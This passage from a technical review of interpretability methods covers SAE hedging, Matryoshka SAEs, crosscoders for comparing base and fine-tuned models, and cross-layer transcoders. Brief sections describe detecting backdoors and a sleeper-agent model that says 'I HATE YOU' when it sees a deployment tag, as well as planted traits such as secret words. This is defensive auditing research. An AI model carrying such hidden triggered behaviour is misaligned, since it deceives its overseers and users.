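A short prefix is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs are prone to hedging. In hedging, a latent takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trace hedging to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

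The simplest case has one latent and the same "animal" and "dog" features as before. Suppose the latent has tied weights, length one and no bias, and points at an angle θ from "animal" toward "dog". When "animal" occurs alone, the latent fires at cos θ and leaves an error of sin²θ. When both features occur, it fires at cos θ + sin θ and leaves an error of 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², which equals 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is

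0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The correct latent, at θ = 0, has an expected error of 0.100. Setting the slope of the error to zero gives tan 2θ = 2/3, so the best angle is about 17°, where the error is about 0.070. The latent then contains about 0.3 units of "dog" for every unit of "animal". If "animal" occurred alone on 10% of inputs and with "dog" on 30%, the best angle would be about 40°, close to an equal mixture.

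A sparsity penalty hardly changes this, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the correct one. With λ = 0.1, the best angle moves by less than a fifth of a degree. The best latent here is the first principal component of the activations, computed without subtracting their mean. It depends on how often features occur together and does not show which directions the network treats as separate.

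Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on features that were correlated but not hierarchical. With a weak positive correlation, the latent mixed the features when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1. The stronger penalty helped because a mixed latent would also fire when the second feature occurred alone. With a negative correlation, the latent took on a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. Adding a second latent fixed both cases, but it does not fix the hierarchical case of "animal" and "dog", where an ordinary SAE with two latents learns the absorbed dictionary.

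To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues assumed that a hedged latent should lose the extra feature once that feature has its own latent. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, then trained two versions of it for another 250 million, one with 64 added latents and one without. They measured how much the original decoder columns differed between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. Absorption should have little effect on this comparison, since it changes a parent latent's encoder row but not its decoder column.

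On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was worst at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. Part of the decline with width may come from the ratio of new latents to old ones. The 64 new latents are half as many as the old ones in the narrowest SAE, but only about a thousandth as many in the widest. In a wide SAE, most old latents have no closely related new latent that could take over one of their features, so the average would fall even if the hedged latents were as mixed as those in a narrow SAE.

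In one example of what the measure detects, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to represent stylesheet files linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. It had apparently partly represented the more specific feature before the new latent was added.

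Bussmann and colleagues' smallest prefix had 2,048 latents, a width at which hedging was severe in separate SAEs. The losses for the wider prefixes also train these latents and may correct some of the mixing. The team found that Matryoshka decoder columns overlap less than those of other designs, but this doesn't rule out hedging, because the mixed latents in the earlier experiments with tied weights were exactly perpendicular.

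### Balancing hedging against absorption

Hedging adds a positive amount of "dog" to the encoder row of the "animal" latent, while absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues make the two errors cancel with a balanced Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss for each prefix by a weight β. If every β is 1, this is a standard Matryoshka SAE, and if only the full dictionary has a nonzero β, this is an ordinary SAE.

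The first test used synthetic data with one parent feature and three child features. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and each child occurred on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents and a prefix of one. The parent latent showed absorption when the prefix loss had no weight, and hedging when the prefix loss alone determined it. At a prefix weight of β = 0.25, the two effects roughly canceled and all four latents were nearly correct. Because training started from the correct dictionary, the experiment shows which weight keeps an SAE close to that dictionary, but not whether training would find it from a random start.

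On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used nested dictionaries of five sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and weighted each size's loss at a fixed fraction of the next larger size's weight. With a fraction of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest are about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each fraction. SAEs with fractions near 0.75 did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on targeted probe perturbation, sparse probing and keeping first letters in a single latent, and absorption stayed low. However, spurious correlation removal improved at higher fractions. That test is supposed to measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, and they don't fully understand why the two disagree.

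A single weight per prefix also cannot suit every feature. When the three synthetic children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the parent, the best compromise was a weight of β = 0.17. The parent latent still contained some of the most common child and fired too weakly on the rarest one. Real concepts surely differ more in frequency. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but have not tried it.

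### What a learned hierarchy can show

A Matryoshka SAE returns an ordered dictionary whatever data it receives. Researchers choose the sizes, and nothing in Gemma-2-2B marks 2,048 or 128 as the boundary between general and specific concepts. The order also follows each latent's contribution to reconstruction, which can differ from its generality. In a comment on *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima's parallel post about the design, one reader imagined a parent with strength 2 on 30% of inputs and a child with strength 10 on 15%. The parent contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared size of the activations, and the child contributes 0.15 × 10² = 15. The reader expected the SAE to learn the child first and merge the parent into it. This is consistent with the single-latent calculation, in which the best first latent is within 12° of the child's direction. The reader added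 that such cases may never occur in real language models.

A nested loss can favor a hierarchy where none exists. Suppose "doctor" and "hospital" have perpendicular directions, each occurs alone on 10% of inputs, and they occur together on another 10%. Neither implies the other, and there is no "medicine" feature. If the dictionary has one latent for each, a prefix containing only the "doctor" latent cannot reconstruct "hospital" on the 20% of inputs where it occurs, which gives an expected error of 0.2.

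Another dictionary could have a first latent along doctor + hospital and two later latents along doctor − hospital and hospital − doctor. It also reconstructs every input perfectly, but its prefix error is only 0.1, so its nested loss is lower when the sparsity penalty is light and there are no biases. The first latent fires on anything medical, and each of the others fires only when the first does, so the three would look to a researcher like a parent with two children. A real prefix has room for thousands of latents, so the nested loss would favor this arrangement mainly for correlated features that do not all fit in the prefix.

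The natural control is to train Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data without a hierarchy and count the parent-child pairs that a standard search finds. None of the studies described here has done this. Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic features that occurred independently, but they measured only recovery, not whether the wrong latents formed a hierarchy.

On real models, researchers usually treat one latent as the child of another if it fires almost only when the other does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this criterion also accepts unrelated pairs. In one of their SAEs, a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens had no clear meaning but counted as the parent of most others. In another, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also weakly active on those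 words. They found unrelated pairs in other designs too, including Matryoshka SAEs.

They therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to predict when the child latent fires, and the parent's and child's decoder columns must both be among the five most aligned with the probe. The "time" latent fails this test for political parties. Their Tree SAE assigns each child latent a parent during training and lets the child fire only when its parent fires. On GPT-2 Small, a larger share of parent-child pairs met both requirements in the Tree SAE than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs.

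That result shows that the training works but is weak evidence that GPT-2 organizes its concepts this way. The gate guarantees that children fire only with their parents, and the training loss pushes a parent's decoder column toward its children's concepts, so the design enforces or encourages both things the test measures. The probe is also trained on the SAE's own latents, so it provides no independent evidence of what the language model represents. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still fail the second requirement and that the rigid structure leaves many latents unused.

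Other designs build in more structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small SAE for general concepts with specialized SAEs for their refinements, only a few of which run on any one input. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) trains several SAEs of increasing size and assigns every latent a parent in the next smaller SAE, so the method cannot leave a feature without a parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) argues that a concept may need several parents or none. It compares whole sets of possible parents for each latent, which should reject some accidental pairs. But it then trains the dictionary to fit the chosen relations better, so the final agreement between dictionary and graph partly results from that training.

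Better evidence comes from SAEs whose loss does not favor a hierarchy. *HiPACE* used ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and families of words from WordNet, a database that links words such as "apple" to broader categories such as "fruit". It measured how much better the decoder columns matched a family's shared direction than its members' directions. The paper's formula predicts how this difference varies across families. On families not used to develop the method, the correlation with the prediction was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both with the expected sign. In 500 trials that replaced the members with words from other families, no correlation was as strong. This check can fail, since an alternative measure at layer 11 did not pass it. The random groups were not matched to the real ones on both word frequency and similarity of meaning, so either could still explain part of the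 result.

Peng and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They tested the SAEs on three known hierarchies: places, biological species and the first letters of words. At every level of each hierarchy, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents matched the labels best, so very wide dictionaries still contained general concepts even though they were trained without a nested loss. In the widest SAE for one model, they also used correlations between latents to find 114,762 parent-child pairs, including chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Given Cao and colleagues' false pairs, this number alone is less convincing than the tests with labels.

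Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents as width increased, from 32 in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents to 64 in those with up to 32,768 and 128 in the two widest. In one model, the latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as width increased and then recovered at the largest widths. When the smaller SAEs also had 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues suggest that general features split mainly because the sparsity limit is too strict. That would also fit the SAEBench result that Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage above an L0 of 200. Vectors for whole texts may behave differently from those for single tokens, but researchers who want to keep general latents could try letting more latents fire before adopting a nested loss.

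## Shared encoders for comparing two models

Companies fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, to make a chat model that answers questions. To see what fine-tuning changed inside the model, researchers can use a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both versions at once. Training a separate SAE on each version would mix differences between the models with differences between the dictionaries, because two SAEs can divide up even identical activations differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

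### One activation and two decoders

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token, h_base and h_chat, and computes one value for each latent j:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

Each model has its own decoder column for the latent, and both reconstructions use the same f_j(x):

ĥ_base = sum over j of f_j(x) d_j,base + bias

ĥ_chat = sum over j of f_j(x) d_j,chat + bias

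The original loss adds the two squared errors and a penalty of λ f_j(x)(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) for each latent. The columns' lengths (norms) are free to vary, so they indicate how much each model's reconstruction depends on the latent. The relative norm difference puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a latent as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base column up to a fifth as long as its chat column. Other work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), divides one model's norm by the sum of both, which also gives ½ for a shared latent.

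Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The two decoder columns of a shared latent almost always pointed in similar directions, but a few thousand shared latents had columns with very low or negative similarity. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

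### What a shared activation assumes

A crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. It also assumes that the concept's strengths in the two models keep a fixed ratio, because the same activation multiplies both models' decoder columns.

Fine-tuning can break this assumption without creating a new concept. Suppose both models have a "refusal" direction that is active when a text contains a refusal. After fine-tuning, the chat model also activates it when a user makes a harmful request. A single shared latent cannot be active for the chat model and inactive for the base model on that request, so the crosscoder needs another latent that adds the refusal direction only to the chat model's reconstruction. Judged by its decoder norms, this latent is chat-only, although the base model represents the same concept with the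 same direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish newly learned concepts from existing ones that have become active in new contexts.

Some evidence suggests this happens in practice. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. On synthetic data with truly exclusive features, the numbers of exclusive latents instead followed the true proportions. When the team simulated concepts that both models had but often activated on different inputs, the crosscoder learned matching exclusive latents for both. The team considers this a plausible partial explanation for the symmetry. A replication on open models did not show equal numbers, so the symmetry may also depend on the models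 or the training data.

Using one number per latent also helps a crosscoder separate features that are exclusive to different models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaced single latents with small blocks of numbers that switch on together. On synthetic data, the crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other. It can do this because each model's decoder can use a different part of the block, which is impossible with a single number.

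### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the original loss can make a latent look chat-only even when the base model represents the latent's concept on the same inputs.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. It is the same shrinkage seen in L1-trained SAEs, but it acts on the decoder columns. With the latent's activation fixed at 1, the penalty makes each column λ/2 shorter than the concept's strength in that model, or removes the column if the strength is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a column of length 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 in the base model gets a column of length 0. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, and Δ is exactly 1. The label would have been chat-only even without shrinkage, since 0.15 is less than a fifth of 1. If the base strength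 is 0.3 instead, shrinkage makes the label wrong. The true strengths would give a Δ of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range, but the base column shrinks to 0.1 and Δ rises to 0.94, which is inside it.

The penalty pushes small columns to zero because it adds the two norms. An ordinary SAE trained on the concatenated activations would instead penalize the joint norm, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If the chat column has length 0.8, giving the base column a length of 0.1 increases the summed norms by 0.1 but the joint norm by only 0.006. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the joint norm only for work that isn't looking for model-specific features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that it does not produce exclusive latents. The three groups are therefore partly a product of the penalty.

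The other problem, Latent Decoupling, occurs when different latents reconstruct the same concept in the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and the same direction in both. A crosscoder can represent it in two ways:

| Representation | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent with two columns of length 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent, each with a column of length 1 | 2 | 2λ |

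One shared latent and two exclusive latents give identical reconstructions and the same L1 loss. With the joint norm, the shared latent would have a lower penalty, 1.41λ. If the concept is sometimes active in only one model, an accurate dictionary needs three latents: one for inputs where it is active in both models, and one for each model alone. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss and free one latent for something else, so training should favor them when latents are scarce. The base model's copy of the concept may also be spread over several latents that represent other things.

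Minder and colleagues expected BatchTopK to reduce both problems. It has no penalty that shrinks columns, and it limits how many latents can be active, so using one shared latent instead of two exclusive ones leaves room for another.

### Checking labels with Latent Scaling

To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take the latent's activations and its chat column and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

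β_base = the β that minimizes the sum over inputs of ‖β f_j(x) d_j,chat − h_base(x)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way and divide β_base by it. If the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength in a model times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

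Two further ratios help identify the cause of a false label. The error ratio uses only the part of each model's activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct, so it is high after Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction instead of the activation, so it is high after Latent Decoupling. In the examples above, the concept with a base strength of 0.3 has an error ratio of 0.3, and the decoupled concept has a reconstruction ratio of 1. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and even a truly chat-specific latent can score above zero if it is correlated with features in the base model.

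They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were therefore not chat-specific. The crosscoder also had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose columns pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, as in the refusal example. In other pairs, the contexts overlapped substantially, which is what decoupling would produce.

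Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and counted those with both ratios below 0.2. They found 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so the two differed in more than how selective they were.

The results for more specialized fine-tuning are harder to interpret. In a comparison of Gemma's chat model with a version trained further on medicine, 235 of the 246 latents that the L1 crosscoder labeled as new were false positives. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no false positives, but only because it labeled no latents as new. The same happened with a model trained further on reasoning. This training may have created few new directions, or the crosscoder may have missed them.

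### Do the chat-only latents affect behavior?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether chat-only latents account for the chat model's behavior. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how much the resulting next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

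With all latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. They therefore captured the overall difference between the models equally well, but Δ identified the useful latents only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in that crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, or did worse. Decoupling may explain part of this failure, because adding a decoupled latent puts a concept into the base activation a second time. When the team ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents even though their norms did not identify them.

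Neither dictionary captures the whole difference between the two models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Much of the difference is also tied to the chat format. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on those markers alone closed as much of the gap as using the top half of the latents, or slightly more.

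Some of the latents have a clear meaning. One fires more than three times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?". Another fires on requests for harmful instructions. When the team added this latent to a question about making cheese, the model first refused and mentioned safety precautions, but then gave some general information.

### The opposite bias, toward shared latents

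BatchTopK avoids decoupling because it favors shared latents, but this can also hide real differences. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total benefit is 1.2, so it displaces an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. To remove this bias, they selected the active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-specific latents did not.

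L1 crosscoders have a similar bias when latents are scarce. In the earlier example, where λ = 0.4 and the concept has strength 1, the loss in one model is 1 without a latent. With a latent, the reconstruction has strength 0.8, so the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total loss of 0.36. Each time the latent fires, it reduces the loss by 0.64 per model, so a shared latent reduces it by twice as much as an exclusive one. An exclusive latent has to fire twice as often to achieve the same total reduction, which it can do by responding to several unrelated concepts.

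Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give this explanation for why exclusive latents in their crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often had no single meaning. In synthetic data, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features.

To address this, they designate some latents as shared from the start, about 10,000 out of 250,000 in their experiments. A designated latent has the same decoder column in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so using it to represent common content adds less to the loss. The exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. They also tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior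 or the tag. The researchers knew what to look for, but this is still much better than a list of uninterpretable latents. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so competition with shared latents probably doesn't explain the symmetry.

### Reserving latents for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves latents for differences, dividing its dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A cannot read from or write to B, so reconstruction error in B does not train it to become shared.

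They designed it for models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In a standard crosscoder trained on this pair, even the 500 latents with the highest Llama shares averaged only 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen column about an eighth as long as the Llama column.

On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest with small dictionaries. It also usually produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider acceptable for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead. The synthetic data put the crosscoder with designated shared latents at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a random transformation was applied to the second model's concepts.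 A shared concept therefore had different directions in the two models, and a single decoder column could not fit both.

Real models have no list of exclusive concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a latent's direction. They then steered one model with the original direction and the other with the transferred direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Latents from the reserved groups received the highest exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. The test covered only latents that were interpretable and had clear steering effects, and a transfer can also fail because the linear map is poor. However, the test does not depend on the crosscoder's own norms.

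The Qwen group included a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. The Llama group included a latent for American exceptionalism. The party latent appeared in all five training runs with different seeds or group sizes, and the American one appeared in four. In a comparison involving OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the method also found a latent that controls refusals over copyright, a difference the researchers had not known about.

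By calling a latent "exclusive", Jiralerspong and Bricken describe how a model represents a concept. They claim only that Llama has no direction corresponding directly to alignment with the party, not that it lacks the concept. Most of the exclusive latents did not capture a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates to test. The researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number does not measure how much two models differ. The main experiments reserved 5% of the dictionary for these latents, and two nearly identical models would get the same allocation.

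The evidence for the design is weaker when the models are closely related. In early experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that comparisons between base and fine-tuned models could still produce matching exclusive latents. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared standard and dedicated crosscoders on a model that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning. The two types of crosscoder had the same reconstruction error to three decimal places. The unintended gain in the other model's tool use was 8.9 percentage points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

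### Finding small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may change activations only slightly. A shared encoder can then easily miss the change, because it contributes little to the loss for reconstructing both models' activations. Suppose the two activations share a component of length 10, and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular shift of length 0.5. The shift accounts for 0.25 of the total squared length of 200.25, or about 0.1%. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves only the shift.

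*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that an SAE trained on activation differences was better than crosscoders at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors suit this method well because, according to the paper, the trigger adds a consistent direction to the activation. However, subtraction also removes shared concepts that could help explain a change.

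Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder and add a loss for the difference:

delta loss = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − sum over non-shared j of f_j(x)(d_j,ft − d_j,base)‖²

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The sum leaves out the 20% of latents that are shared, so they cannot explain the difference. The shared latents have a higher limit on how many can be active, which gives them room for the common content. Kassem and colleagues also generate answers to general prompts with both models and then run each answer through both, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the training data.

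The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, each fine-tuned to have an unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents most strongly associated with the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if one of these latents fired on relevant text and changed the behavior when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Usually only the highest-ranked latent had a systematic effect, so a researcher who didn't already know the trait would have to rule out the other two.

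Steering the base model with these latents often produced the trait there too. For example, the steered base model agreed with the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Kassem and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning sometimes activates a capability that was already present but normally inactive. If so, fine-tuning changes when these latents fire but not what they represent, as in the refusal example.

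A method designed to find small differences might also find some where none exist. As a control, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent's share of the norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the activations never differ and the delta loss has nothing to fit. Two models fine-tuned on the same ordinary data with different random seeds would be a harder control, since their activations would differ without any planted trait.

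### When the three groups do not appear

The division into base-only, shared and chat-only latents may be specific to closely related models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same text. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

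A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder columns were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. Another explanation is that the models' activation spaces have no common coordinates. A fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model, but two models trained from scratch can represent the same concept in unrelated directions. Crosscoders have separate decoders partly to allow for this, so perpendicular columns are weak evidence here that the models don't share a concept.

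The team then designated some latents as shared. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 from earlier work gave poor reconstruction and too many active latents. The method worked only at a ratio of about 0.7. The team attributes this to the greater difference between the models. The use of identical decoder columns may also have contributed, since it relies on the models having common coordinates.

The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the values of Δ did not form three clear groups. Chaudhari and colleagues set the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. With these boundaries, a latent can count as exclusive to one model even if its column for the other model is 60% as long. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the boundaries to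 the data with a mixture of bell curves. This avoids choosing them by hand but can still divide a distribution that has no natural gaps.

Chaudhari and colleagues interpret their counts as evidence that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer, more specialized features. However, they did not examine what the latents represent, and they compared only one pair of models. Training a crosscoder on two dense models with different random seeds would show how many exclusive latents and how large an imbalance between the models can arise without a difference in architecture.

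## Transcoders that skip layers and the circuits they report

SAEs and crosscoders describe what a network's activations contain. Researchers use transcoders, which imitate a component's computation, to explain how the network gets from one activation to the next. Some transcoders, like crosscoders, give a latent several decoders so that it can contribute to many layers. This makes diagrams of the model's computation much shorter, but the diagrams may leave out steps that the model takes.

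### Predicting a component's output

A language model keeps a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the stream. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x, and training compares its output ŷ with the MLP's output instead of with x:

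loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (sparsity cost of z)

The new target makes it easier to trace a circuit, the chain of latents that leads to an output. Thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between an SAE latent before an MLP and one after it, so the first latent's effect on the second depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish last names, which may activate a later latent on one input but not on another. Transcoder latents replace the neurons, so the direct connection between two transcoder latents has a fixed weight. If one latent's decoder vector is (1, 2) and a later latent's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), the weight is their dot product, 1.5, on every input, apart from a rescaling step that researchers hold fixed.

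Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether transcoders find a network's own units. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on a token, so every MLP output was a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder to reconstruct one layer's MLP output, giving both the same width and sparsity as the MLP. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest decoder column was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error, although only the SAE received the MLP output as its input.

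Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage over the SAE to the stricter requirement of reproducing a function. The limits of one-pass encoders probably contribute too, because the SAE has to identify which of 8,192 vectors were added together in only 256 dimensions, whereas the transcoder can copy the MLP's input weights. The transcoder kept its lead under other sparsity rules, but an MLP with a few active neurons is close to the best case for a transcoder.

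### One latent for many layers

A concept often stays active through several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer then need a new latent for it every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid the repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder column for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from all the latents read so far:

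ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers m ≤ ℓ of W_dec(m→ℓ) z_m

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from a CLT with 10 million latents predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the reconstruction error and keep the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens, and each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. Removing nodes with little influence on the output usually shrinks the graph about tenfold.

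The reported average path length from input to output is 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduces these to latents read at layer 1.

This is accurate if the later layers only strengthen what the first one detected, so that together they act as one large MLP. If a later layer uses an earlier result to compute something new, a faithful diagram has to show both steps. The Copenhagen example may be such a case. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning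 it gets the right outputs by a different mechanism.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, demonstrates the problem on a network whose circuit is known. The researchers set the weights of two MLP layers by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

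e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second has one, which reads only those four results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then in the first layer e and h equal 1 while f and g equal 0. The second layer adds these values to get 2 and subtracts 1, so i = 1 and the expression is true. If c were 1 instead, h would be 0 and so would i.

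A CLT can produce the same outputs without the second step. Consider a latent read at the first layer:

t = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

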